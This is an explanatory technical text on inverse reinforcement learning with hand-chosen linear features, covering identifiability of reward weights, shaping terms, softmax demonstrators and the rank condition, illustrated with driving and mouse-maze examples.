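# Identifying Reward Weights from Demonstrations When the Features Are Chosen by Hand

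## Rewards written as weighted sums of features

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what a person or system is trying to achieve from the choices it makes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which gives each action in each situation a numerical score, and a computer searches for behaviour that earns high scores. In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown and has to be inferred from recorded behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists some of the people who face this problem: labour economists watching workers choose between job offers, health researchers who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and engineers with recordings of expert drivers or helicopter pilots.

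Researchers usually pick a short list of measurable things the person may care about, called features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. They then search for the weights rather than over every possible reward. Whether the recorded choices are enough to determine the weights depends a good deal on which features the researchers pick.

### States, actions and long-run value

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker is in a state s (for a driver, the lane, the speed and the positions of other cars) and takes an action a, such as steering left. The transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) give the chance that each state s′ comes next. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The transition probabilities, the available actions and the discount factor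 together make up the setting.

A policy π is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. Its long-run value is the discounted total of reward that it can expect to collect:

V(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The expectation E averages over the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy itself.

The demonstrator is the person or agent whose choices the researcher observes. The inverse problem is to find the reward r, given the setting and a record of the demonstrator's states and actions. The standard version, as in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018), assumes perfect knowledge of everything in the decision process except the reward. Even with this knowledge, many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

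### The linear reward and its feature counts

With k features the reward is

r(s,a) = w·f(s,a) = w₁f₁(s,a) + w₂f₂(s,a) + … + wₖfₖ(s,a)

Each fᵢ is a measured property of the state and action, for example 1 if the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise. Each weight wᵢ is a fixed number that determines how much that property counts for or against the action.

The convenience of this form shows up in the long-run value. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the linear reward into the formula for value. Because the weights never change from step to step, they come out in front of the sum and of the expectation:

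V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·f(sₜ,aₜ) ] = w·E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ,aₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the feature counts, where each count is the expected discounted total of one feature under the policy π. If γ is 0.9, a feature that equals 1 at every step has a count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and one that equals 1 only at the third step has a count of 0.81.

However complicated a policy is, its value depends on only k numbers, its feature counts. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same value whatever the weights are. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to define "similar behaviour" precisely, saying that an imitator behaves like the demonstrator if their feature counts match. The researcher can estimate the demonstrator's counts without knowing the weights, by adding up the discounted features along each recorded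 run and averaging over the runs.

### Why researchers choose the features themselves

Arora and colleagues state the assumption that the features are "known to or selected by the learner", which leaves only the weights to find. The first reason for working this way is that it reduces the number of unknowns. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid, which has 16,384 states. They divided the grid into 64 blocks and gave each block one feature, so the reward had 64 unknown weights instead of 16,384 unknown entries.

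Fewer unknowns need less data. On that grid the method came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few recorded runs, far fewer than the rival methods that copied actions directly. It needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng supplied in advance the list of blocks that carried any reward (each block had a one-in-ten chance of doing so). Their theory points the same way. To get within ε of the demonstrator's long-run reward with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe m runs, where

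m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

and this number grows slightly faster than the number of features k.

Abbeel and Ng point out that a weighted sum can represent any reward if every state-action pair has its own feature. The restriction comes from keeping the list of features short, which is also the main appeal of the approach.

A second reason is that people can read the result. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give interpretability as one ground for preferring linear rewards, and add that a researcher can put any nonlinear relationship inside a feature. Turning a vague aim into a feature takes a good deal of judgement before anyone fits a weight. In their examples, "avoid tolls" becomes minimising cost, and then the price of the trip in dollars. "Drive smoothly" becomes minimising discomfort, and then a passenger satisfaction score. For collisions they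 suggest proxies such as peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) wanted two single-seat powered vehicles to travel abreast so that the passengers could talk. They recorded ten pairs of people driving for 409 minutes in an office corridor. Their planner uses eight features, including speed, acceleration, the separation between the vehicles and the bearing from one to the other. Most measure deviation from a preferred value. For example, the drivers kept about 1.4 metres apart, so the planner penalises being nearer or farther than the preferred distance. After scaling the features to make the weights comparable, Morales and Ferreri report weights of 3.00 on speed, 2.00 on separation and 0.53 on bearing. Inverse reinforcement learning supplied only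 these weights; a separate step supplied the preferred values and scales, and the researchers chose the features.

### One problem in three fields

The question predates its name in machine learning. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace it to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find the objective for which a given rule for steering a system is best. Engineers still call this inverse optimal control, and researchers on human movement adopted both the name and the method. One reason for their interest was Neville Hogan's 1984 proposal that primates move their limbs to minimise jerk, a one-feature reward that he wrote down by hand.

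Economists, working separately, also commonly write the reward as a sum of known functions multiplied by unknown coefficients. They do so in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe a series of choices over time, each among a few options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces these models to John Rust's 1987 work, which extended Daniel McFadden's model of a single choice.

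Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem to Markov decision processes in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward when nobody can write one down. They described the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms. The first handled a table of rewards over finitely many states, the second handled linear rewards over state spaces that could be infinite, and the third worked from a finite set of observed runs, which is what researchers usually have. Because many rewards fit the same policy, Ng and Russell suggested picking one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng's paper followed four years later.

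### Optimal and softmax demonstrators

To get from choices back to a reward, a researcher needs an assumption about how the reward produces choices. Two are common, and both start from the long-run value of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there:

Q(s,a) = w·f(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of arriving in s′.

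An optimal demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q, so V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) available in s. Real data quickly contradict this assumption, because people in what looks like the same state do different things. An optimal demonstrator would do so only if actions tied exactly for the highest Q. As Rawat and Rust explain, the model then cannot account for the variation in the data.

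A softmax demonstrator takes better actions more often, without always taking the best one:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b))

The denominator sums over all actions b available in s so that the probabilities add up to one. For this demonstrator, V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)), a smoothed version of the maximum. If there are two actions and their values differ by 0.1, the demonstrator chooses the better one about 52% of the time, and if they differ by 5, more than 99% of the time. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes the same pattern, in which choices go from nearly random to nearly always the best available as the stakes rise.

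Many writers divide every Q by a noise level σ before taking exponentials. As σ shrinks towards zero, the softmax demonstrator approaches the optimal one, and as σ grows, its choices become uniformly random. Doubling σ has the same effect on behaviour as halving every weight, so researchers often set σ to 1 and let the size of the weights reflect the noise level. Morales and Ferreri, who fitted a softmax model, can therefore interpret larger weights as a sign of a more deterministic driver.

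For a softmax demonstrator, Q(s,a) is the weights times the feature counts that follow from taking a in s, plus a term that the smoothing adds to the long-run value because later choices are noisy.

Economists explain the noise in a person's choices by assuming that the person always picks the best option, given passing influences on each option that the researcher cannot see. If those influences follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the softmax formula. In machine learning, the usual explanation is that the demonstrator gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied, with variety measured by entropy. Kang proves that the two accounts give identical choice probabilities when their scales match, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. They still make different claims about the person, since the scatter reflects real wants that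 the researcher missed in the first account and a taste for variety in the second.

### Copying behaviour and learning what someone values

People who fit rewards to choices have one of two aims, each with a different standard of success. Some want a machine that behaves as the demonstrator did. The most direct way to get one is to fit a rule from states to actions, without using rewards. Learning a reward can still help because, as Abbeel and Ng observe of motorway driving, the pattern of traffic is different each time, so a recorded path can't be reused.

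For this aim the weights need not be right. Suppose a policy π has feature counts within a distance ε of the demonstrator's counts μ_E. For any weight vector w of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

so the policy earns within ε of what the demonstrator earns, by the demonstrator's own unknown standard. Abbeel and Ng state plainly that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

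Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator in which the car moved at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The 15 features described the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first and then preferred the right lane, the demonstrator's share of discounted time in the right lane was 0.598 and the learned policy's was 0.604. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 in this style and +0.234 in the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. These signs fit the two styles, but Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

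Others want the weights themselves, either to learn what the person values or to predict what the person will do when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the market would look under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only copied how Danes behave under the old tax, even perfectly, could not have predicted these effects. The forecast also depended on estimating the preferences correctly, because wrong ones could have fit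 the old data just as well and still produced a wrong forecast.

### A driver deciding whether to overtake

A small example makes the second aim concrete. A driver on a motorway comes up behind a slower car and has three options. The researcher has chosen two features, speed gained and discomfort, and has measured both for each option:

| Action | Speed gained | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0 | 0 |
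| Mild overtake | 1 | 2 |
| Hard overtake | 2 | 4 |

The reward of an action is w₁ times the speed gained plus w₂ times the discomfort. Most people would guess that w₁ is positive and w₂ negative. For simplicity, suppose the choice has no effect on later traffic. Future rewards then add the same amount to all three options, so the options differ only in immediate reward. The researcher watches the driver face this choice thousands of times, counts how often the driver picks each option, and wants to infer w₁ and w₂ from those counts.

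## What choices can reveal about any reward

The motorway example had only two unknown weights, but without features the researcher would need a separate reward for every action in every state. The driver's choice also had no effect on later traffic, whereas most choices do affect what comes next. Suppose instead that the driver comes up behind a lorry and decides once whether to overtake. Keeping lane means following the lorry from then on, and overtaking means having open road from then on. After the decision, each state offers only one action. The driver overtakes 69% of the time, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise level of 1.

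Two quite different rewards produce exactly this behaviour:

| State and action | Driver A, who wants open road | Driver B, who enjoys overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the lorry, keep lane | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the lorry, overtake | −1 | 0.8 |
| Following the lorry | 0 | 0 |
| On open road | 0.2 | 0 |

Driver A gets a reward of −1 for overtaking and 0.2 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later rewards are worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 when they begin and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the moment of decision, so overtaking has a long-run value of −1 + 1.8 = 0.8. Driver B gets a reward of 0.8 immediately for overtaking and nothing afterwards. Keeping lane is worth 0 to both drivers, so the softmax formula gives both a 69% chance of overtaking.

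### Identifiability and unlimited data

A reward is identifiable if unlimited data on the demonstrator's choices would determine it uniquely, given the stated assumptions, which here are that the demonstrator follows the softmax formula and that the researcher knows the setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, split the researcher's task into estimating the policy and working back from the policy to the reward. The share of visits to state s on which the demonstrator takes action a converges to π(a|s) as the record grows, as long as the visits continue. Identifiability concerns only the second step, so the question arises even for a researcher who knows the policy perfectly.

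More data therefore reduce estimation error but not the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with n recorded runs the squared error in a linear reward's weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Their error measure does not count changes that leave behaviour the same, so a researcher could reduce that error to zero and still have picked the wrong column of the table.

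A good fit to the data does not help tell the two columns apart, because both give every possible record of the driver's choices the same probability. Kang points out that no estimator can separate two rewards that generate data with the same distribution. Successful imitation does not help, since a machine trained on either column would overtake 69% of the time.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) add in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the definition must state which rewards count as equivalent. If adding 5 to every reward doesn't change what the demonstrator does, no data could reveal the exact numbers. They therefore call a reward identifiable "up to" an equivalence relation, meaning that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they are equivalent.

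A constant reward fits any behaviour by an optimal demonstrator, because it makes every action optimal. Papers often use this example to illustrate the ambiguity, but it doesn't apply to a softmax demonstrator, which would choose uniformly at random under a constant reward (if every state offers the same number of actions). Any regular pattern in a softmax demonstrator's choices therefore rules out a constant reward.

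### Adding a constant and changing the scale

Add a constant c to every reward. If the process never ends, every long-run value rises by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

whatever the demonstrator does. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so they stay the same. If every run lasts exactly T steps, each run gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and again the choices do not change.

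Adding the same constant to the reward at every step can change which behavior is best when the demonstrator can influence how long the run lasts. Suppose a shopper loses 1 for every minute spent in a shop and can leave at any time. Adding 2 to the reward for each of those minutes turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the shopper now does better by staying. The researcher can prevent this by treating the time after leaving as part of the run and adding 2 to those minutes as well.

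Choices also don't determine the scale of the rewards, because scaling up every reward has the same effect on choices as reducing the noise level σ. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) therefore measure all rewards in units of σ in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

The convention does little harm when the researcher studies one person, because ratios between reward differences do not depend on the unit. It matters more when comparing people. If one driver's fitted rewards are twice another's, the first driver may care twice as much, or may care the same amount but choose more consistently.

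### Shaping terms

In the lorry table, Driver B's rewards are Driver A's with 1.8 added to overtaking and 0.2 subtracted from every step on open road. This moves reward from the open road to the action that leads there, which is different from both of the changes described above.

A change of this kind is a shaping term. It starts from any function h that assigns a number to each state, and adds to the reward of each action

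h(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. For the two drivers, h is −2 on open road and 0 elsewhere. Overtaking gains 0 − 0.9 × (−2) = 1.8, and each step on open road gains −2 − 0.9 × (−2) = −0.2.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied such terms because programmers often give a learning agent extra rewards to guide its training, a practice called reward shaping, and some of these extras had led agents to learn the wrong behaviour. They proved that an extra reward leaves the optimal policies intact if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. (In the notation used here, h = −Φ.) Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies. Any other change may produce a worse policy, unless the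 programmer can assume more about the setting.

The reason is a cancellation. Along any run the discounted extras add up to

[h(s₀) − γh(s₁)] + γ[h(s₁) − γh(s₂)] + γ²[h(s₂) − γh(s₃)] + … = h(s₀)

so every run from the same starting state gains the same amount, and no policy can gain more than another.

If the run stops, one term at the end is not cancelled. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), citing a 2017 result by Grześ, explains that the potential must therefore be zero in every state where a finite run ends. The same condition explains the shopper example. Adding a constant c is the same as using a shaping term with h = c/(1 − γ) in every state. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, h is 10, and each ordinary step gains 10 − 9 = 1. On the last step the next state's h must be zero, so a true shaping term would add 10, but the constant adds only 1.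 The constant therefore makes leaving early less attractive relative to staying than it was before.

Ng and colleagues' result concerns optimal agents. Kang gives a short proof that shaping also leaves a softmax demonstrator's behaviour unchanged. Set σ to 1, write E for the average over next states, and let the new reward be r + h(s) − γE[h(s′)]. Try the guess that the value of each state rises by exactly h, from V to V + h. The new value of an action is then

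r(s,a) + h(s) − γE[h(s′)] + γE[V(s′) + h(s′)] = Q(s,a) + h(s)

and the new value of the state is

log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a) + h(s)) = V(s) + h(s)

which agrees with the guess. Because γ is below 1, the equations for the values have only one bounded solution, so the guess is correct. The choice probabilities are

exp(Q(s,a) + h(s)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b) + h(s)) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b))

since the factor exp(h(s)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002.

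### One free number per state

It would be convenient if shaping were one source of ambiguity among many, some of them easier to remove. Cao and colleagues proved that, for a softmax demonstrator in a single setting with a known noise level, there are no others. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward produces that policy and has v as its long-run value:

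r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

(They write λ for the noise level σ.)

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s,a) with r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] and solving for r gives the formula above with V in place of v. So if the researcher knows the value of every state, only one reward is possible.

Every v is allowed. If r is defined by the formula, the value of each action is σ log π(a|s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum over actions is then v(s) + σ log Σ_a π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one, so v satisfies the value equations. Therefore, any two rewards with the same policy differ by a shaping term, whose h is the difference between their value functions.

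Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, the reward has nk unknown entries. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the last probability in each state follows from the others. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. A grid with 16,384 states and four moves in each has 65,536 rewards, and the full policy supplies only 49,152 numbers. The lorry example has four rewards and one informative probability, which leaves three numbers free for the three states. The free numbers already include the constant, since it is a shaping term. If the noise level is unknown, the scale is one more free number.

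According to Cao and colleagues, the difficulty arises because an action's long-run value combines immediate reward with preferences over future states. Separating the two requires more information, such as a short list of features, observations in a second setting, or a known reward for one action in each state. A purely mathematical rule can also pick a single answer. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion to select one reward from each shaping family. This gives researchers a definite target to estimate, but the demonstrator's actual reward may be a different member of the family.

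Cao and colleagues worked with finitely many states and actions, whereas speed and position vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result to continuous spaces in 2026, for runs of fixed length and bounded rewards that may change from step to step. The same ambiguity remains, and the reward can also change freely on any set of states and actions that the demonstrator visits with probability zero, such as a single exact speed, or a road that nobody can reach from the starting point. They also prove a test for whether a change in reward can be detected from the demonstrator's choices. The test uses the expected total of the change over the rest of the run, assuming that the demonstrator carries on as before. The change is undetectable exactly when this total does not depend on the action taken now, leaving aside cases of probability zero.

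These results depend on the softmax formula, under which every action has a nonzero probability. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a counterexample in which a penalty based on the 2-norm replaces entropy. Under such a rule, some actions can have a probability of exactly zero. Lowering the reward for an action that is never chosen then does not change the data, so shaping no longer accounts for all the ambiguity in the reward.

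### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s). The reward for an action is then the noise level times the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it in that state. This reward fits any softmax demonstrator perfectly, and a researcher can write it down without knowing the transitions or the discount factor.

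For the lorry driver, using the log of each action's probability as the reward gives log 0.69 = −0.37 for overtaking, log 0.31 = −1.17 for keeping lane, and 0 afterwards, when only one action is available. The difference of 0.8 between overtaking and keeping lane is the same as Driver B's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such rewards "myopic", because every state has the same long-run value of zero, so looking ahead gains nothing. The immediate reward already includes whatever the real demonstrator expected from the future.

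A researcher can use the log-policy to answer two kinds of question without resolving the ambiguity in the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it gives the correct difference in long-run reward between any two policies, if the transitions and discount factor stay the same. Replacing the true reward with the log-policy shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. The log-policy also correctly predicts how a softmax demonstrator would behave after losing some options, for example when a website removes a product from a menu, provided that the remaining options lead where they did before.

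A reward that fits the old data perfectly can give a wrong forecast when the transitions change. Suppose roadworks fill the motorway with lorries, so that overtaking one only puts the driver behind the next. For Driver A, overtaking now carries a penalty of 1 and no benefit, and the chance of it falls to 27%. The log-policy is still 0.8 higher for overtaking and still predicts 69%. If the real driver is A, that forecast is wrong by 42 percentage points.

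The error comes from the old transition probabilities inside the shaping term. Driver B's reward for overtaking still includes 1.8 for reaching the open road after the open road is gone. A researcher who knew h could recompute the term for the new traffic and get the right forecast. But the choices reveal only the total for each action, not how much of it is shaping. The extra rewards of Ng and colleagues avoid this problem because they depend on the state the agent reaches, so they adjust when the transitions change.

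Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a change in government policy also changes people's decision rules, as in the Danish car-tax example. The log-policy is especially vulnerable to this problem because it contains only the old decision rule.

### Same policy, same totals, same reward

How much ambiguity a researcher can accept therefore depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works this out systematically, by cataloguing which changes to a reward leave which quantities unchanged and then ordering the results. For runs of a fixed length, three levels of agreement between two rewards matter most, each stricter than the one before:

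- **Same policy.** Both rewards produce the same choice probabilities in the setting where the researcher observed the demonstrator.
- **Same trajectory totals.** The discounted totals of the two rewards differ by the same constant for every possible run from a given starting state. Both rewards therefore put the runs in the same order, with the same gaps between them.
- **Same reward up to a constant.** The two rewards differ by the same number for every action in every state.

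For both driver A and driver B, keeping lane has a total reward of 0 and overtaking has a total of 0.8, yet their reward functions differ by more than a constant. A recovered reward is good enough for imitation if it produces the same policy as the true one, but forecasting behavior under different transition laws requires a closer match. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a recovered reward carries over to all sufficiently similar transition laws if and only if it matches the true one up to a constant. This result assumes softmax choice or something close to it.

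Kim and colleagues study demonstrators who act for a known number of steps, and define two kinds of identifiability. A model is weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the total reward of each trajectory, and strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the reward itself up to a constant.

When each action has only one possible outcome and all runs start from the same state, weak identifiability always holds. The probability of a run is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If one run is twice as common as another, its total reward is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. The researcher can find the difference in total reward between any two runs this way.

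When outcomes are random, choices may not reveal differences in reward. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to a state drawn uniformly at random, and one state's reward is 10 higher than the others'. No action makes that state more likely, so the demonstrator chooses uniformly, just as it would if all states had the same reward. Its choices therefore don't show that runs passing through that state have higher totals. Kim and colleagues warn that researchers often apply the exponential formula to uncertain outcomes too, by multiplying in the transition probabilities, and that this can give the wrong distribution of runs.

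Finding individual rewards from the totals means solving a set of equations. Without discounting, each run gives one equation, in which the run's total equals the sum of each state-action pair's reward times the number of times the run uses that pair. The equations have a single solution if the rank of the table of visit counts equals the number of state-action pairs, meaning there are as many independent equations as unknowns.

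Kim and colleagues consider settings in which the demonstrator can get from any state-action pair to any other. They show that if the model is weakly identifiable and the runs are long enough, strong identifiability holds exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. A computer can check this in time proportional to the number of links between pairs.

Kim and colleagues apply the result to a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze. If the floor is chequered and the mouse must move one square at every step, it alternates between black and white squares. Adding 1 to the reward on every black square and subtracting 1 on every white square then changes the total reward by the same amount for all paths of the same length from the same starting square, so the mouse's choices cannot reveal the change. If the mouse can stay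 still, it can collect the extra reward on a black square repeatedly, and the change affects its behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore advise designing the maze so that the mouse can stay still.

This is consistent with the theorem that leaves one number per state free, because the demonstrator here has a deadline. A demonstrator with a known number of steps left changes its policy as the end approaches, while its reward stays the same, so the researcher sees how the same reward shapes choices with different numbers of steps remaining. On the last step, the choices reflect immediate reward alone. If the driver meets the lorry one step before leaving the motorway, Driver A overtakes 27% of the time and Driver B still overtakes 69% of the time.

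Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes and to any known final reward. They require that the demonstrator can reach every state at some common time, and that the time it spends in each state varies enough across action sequences. If the reward may change from step to step, all of the ambiguity remains.

The advice about the maze therefore works only if the mouse is allowed to stay still, knows how many steps remain, plans for them, and wants the same things until the end. The last three are strong assumptions about a mouse, and a researcher would need evidence for them before treating the fitted rewards as what the animal values.

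## When observed choices fix the feature weights

If every state and action has its own reward, a softmax demonstrator's choices leave one number per state undetermined. A reward built from a few features has far fewer unknowns, and this often removes the ambiguity. But ambiguity can remain even with only two weights, as the example of a driver deciding whether to overtake will show.

### Three answers for one driver

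The driver can keep lane, overtake mildly or overtake hard. These options have speed gains of 0, 1 and 2 and discomforts of 0, 2 and 4, respectively. Suppose the driver keeps lane 9.0% of the time, overtakes mildly 24.5% of the time and overtakes hard 66.5% of the time. The log-odds of one option over another are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Relative to keeping lane, they are 1 for a mild overtake and 2 for a hard one.

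With a noise level of 1 and no effect on later traffic, the log-odds equal the difference in immediate reward, so

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

2w₁ + 4w₂ = 2

The second equation is twice the first, so any pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 reproduces the driver's choices exactly.

The pairs on that line disagree about other choices. Suppose a smoother car gives the driver an option with a speed gain of 1 and a discomfort of only 1, and the only alternative is keeping lane:

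| Weights on speed and discomfort | Reward of a mild overtake | Reward of the new option | Predicted chance of taking the new option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (5, −2) | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The weights (−1, 1) also fit. They describe a driver who dislikes speed and enjoys discomfort, and they give the new option a chance of 0.50. A researcher who assumes that nobody enjoys discomfort can rule this pair out. On the rest of the line, the new option's reward is at least 1, so its chance is at least 0.73. This bound is useful, but the driver's choices alone don't establish it without the assumption.

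Ten overtakes of different strength, each with twice as much discomfort as speed, would all put the same constraint on the weights. They would still test the model, because if the hard overtake had log-odds of 1.5, no pair of weights would fit all the choices. To find the weights, the researcher needs an option with a different ratio of discomfort to speed. If the driver had the smoother car and took the new option 88% of the time, then w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the only solution is (3, −1).

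### Turning choices into equations for the weights

Most actions also change what the demonstrator meets later. Rawat and Rust describe how economists include this. For each state and action, let R(s,a) be the vector of discounted feature counts that the demonstrator can expect after taking a in s and then following its usual policy π:

R(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Σ π(a′|s′) R(s′,a′)

The sums run over the next states s′ and the next actions a′. With a noise level of 1, the term that the smoothing adds to the long-run value is

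C(s,a) = γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Σ π(a′|s′) [ −log π(a′|s′) + C(s′,a′) ]

The long-run value is then Q(s,a) = w·R(s,a) + C(s,a). Since the softmax formula makes log-odds equal to differences in Q,

log [π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = w·[R(s,a) − R(s,a′)] + C(s,a) − C(s,a′)

The researcher can compute everything in this equation except w, because R and C depend only on the features, the setting and the observed policy. The weights then follow from linear equations. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller built an estimator on this idea in 1993. As Rawat and Rust explain, it solves one linear system per feature and one more for the correction C before the search for w begins, whereas the older method solves the demonstrator's whole planning problem again for every trial value of w. The newer method is somewhat less precise, because errors in the estimated policy carry over into R and C.

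For the driver behind the lorry, suppose there are two features, one that equals 1 for the act of overtaking and one that equals 1 at every step on open road. Overtaking gives feature counts of 1 and 0.9 × 10 = 9, and keeping lane gives 0 for both. The correction is zero because each later state offers one action and log 1 = 0. The driver's log-odds of 0.8 therefore give a single equation, w₁ + 9w₂ = 0.8, which both Driver A's weights (−1, 0.2) and Driver B's weights (0.8, 0) satisfy.

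The correction can be large when some states offer more actions than others. Suppose the open road has two lanes, which the driver uses equally, while following the lorry still offers only one action. Each step on the open road then adds log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the correction for overtaking comes to 0.9 × 0.69/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.2. If the driver still overtakes 69% of the time, w₁ + 9w₂ = 0.8 − 6.2 = −5.4. A researcher who lists the two lanes as separate actions would therefore conclude that the driver dislikes what overtaking brings, whereas listing them as a single action would lead to the opposite conclusion. The correction is known only after the researcher has decided what counts as an action.

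### The rank condition

The general result uses a table D with one column per feature. One action in each state serves as the reference, and each other action in that state gives a row of D, the difference between its R and the reference action's R. With n states and m actions in each, D has n(m − 1) rows.

The rank of D is the number of independent equations it supplies. If the rank equals the number of features k, only one w solves the equations. If the rank is lower, some nonzero vector v satisfies Dv = 0, so for any solution w, w + v is also a solution.

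The researcher computed R and C from the observed policy π, so we still need to show that a demonstrator with weights w + v would follow π. Let Q′ = (w + v)·R + C. The differences in Q′ between actions match the observed log-odds, so applying the softmax formula to Q′ gives π. The average of −log π + Q′ over the actions in a state then equals log Σ exp(Q′), which is the softmax value of that state. Q′ therefore satisfies the value equations for the reward (w + v)·f. Those equations have only one solution, so a demonstrator with weights w + v follows π.

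So for a softmax demonstrator in one known setting, the weights are identifiable exactly when D has rank k.

Rawat and Rust write that the reward is usually assumed to have fewer parameters than the n(m − 1) free choice probabilities. The weights can't be unique without enough probabilities, but having enough doesn't guarantee that they are. For example, a driver who can keep lane or choose among ten proportional overtakes has ten free probabilities and two weights, but the rank is still 1, so the weights aren't unique.

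### Null directions are shaping terms

A null direction is a change v in the weights that leaves the demonstrator's predicted behaviour the same. In the overtaking example it is (2, −1), and adding it repeatedly moves the weights from (1, 0) to (3, −1) and then to (5, −2). For the driver behind the lorry it is (9, −1).

Null directions have a simple description: v is one exactly when the reward v·f is a shaping term. Suppose first that Dv = 0. Then v·R(s,a) is the same for every action in a state, and can be written h(s). Multiplying the equation for R by v gives

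h(s) = v·f(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′)

which rearranges to v·f(s,a) = h(s) − γE[h(s′)], a shaping term. In the other direction, if v·f is a shaping term, its discounted total from state s is h(s) whatever the demonstrator does, so v·R(s,a) = h(s) for every action and Dv = 0.

For the lorry, (9, −1)·f is five times the shaping term that separates Driver A from Driver B. For the overtaking example, (2, −1)·f is zero for every option, which is the shaping term with h = 0. Linearly dependent features always have a combination that is zero for every option, so the features must be independent for choices to fix the weights. Independence is not sufficient, because the two lorry features are independent and choices still don't fix their weights.

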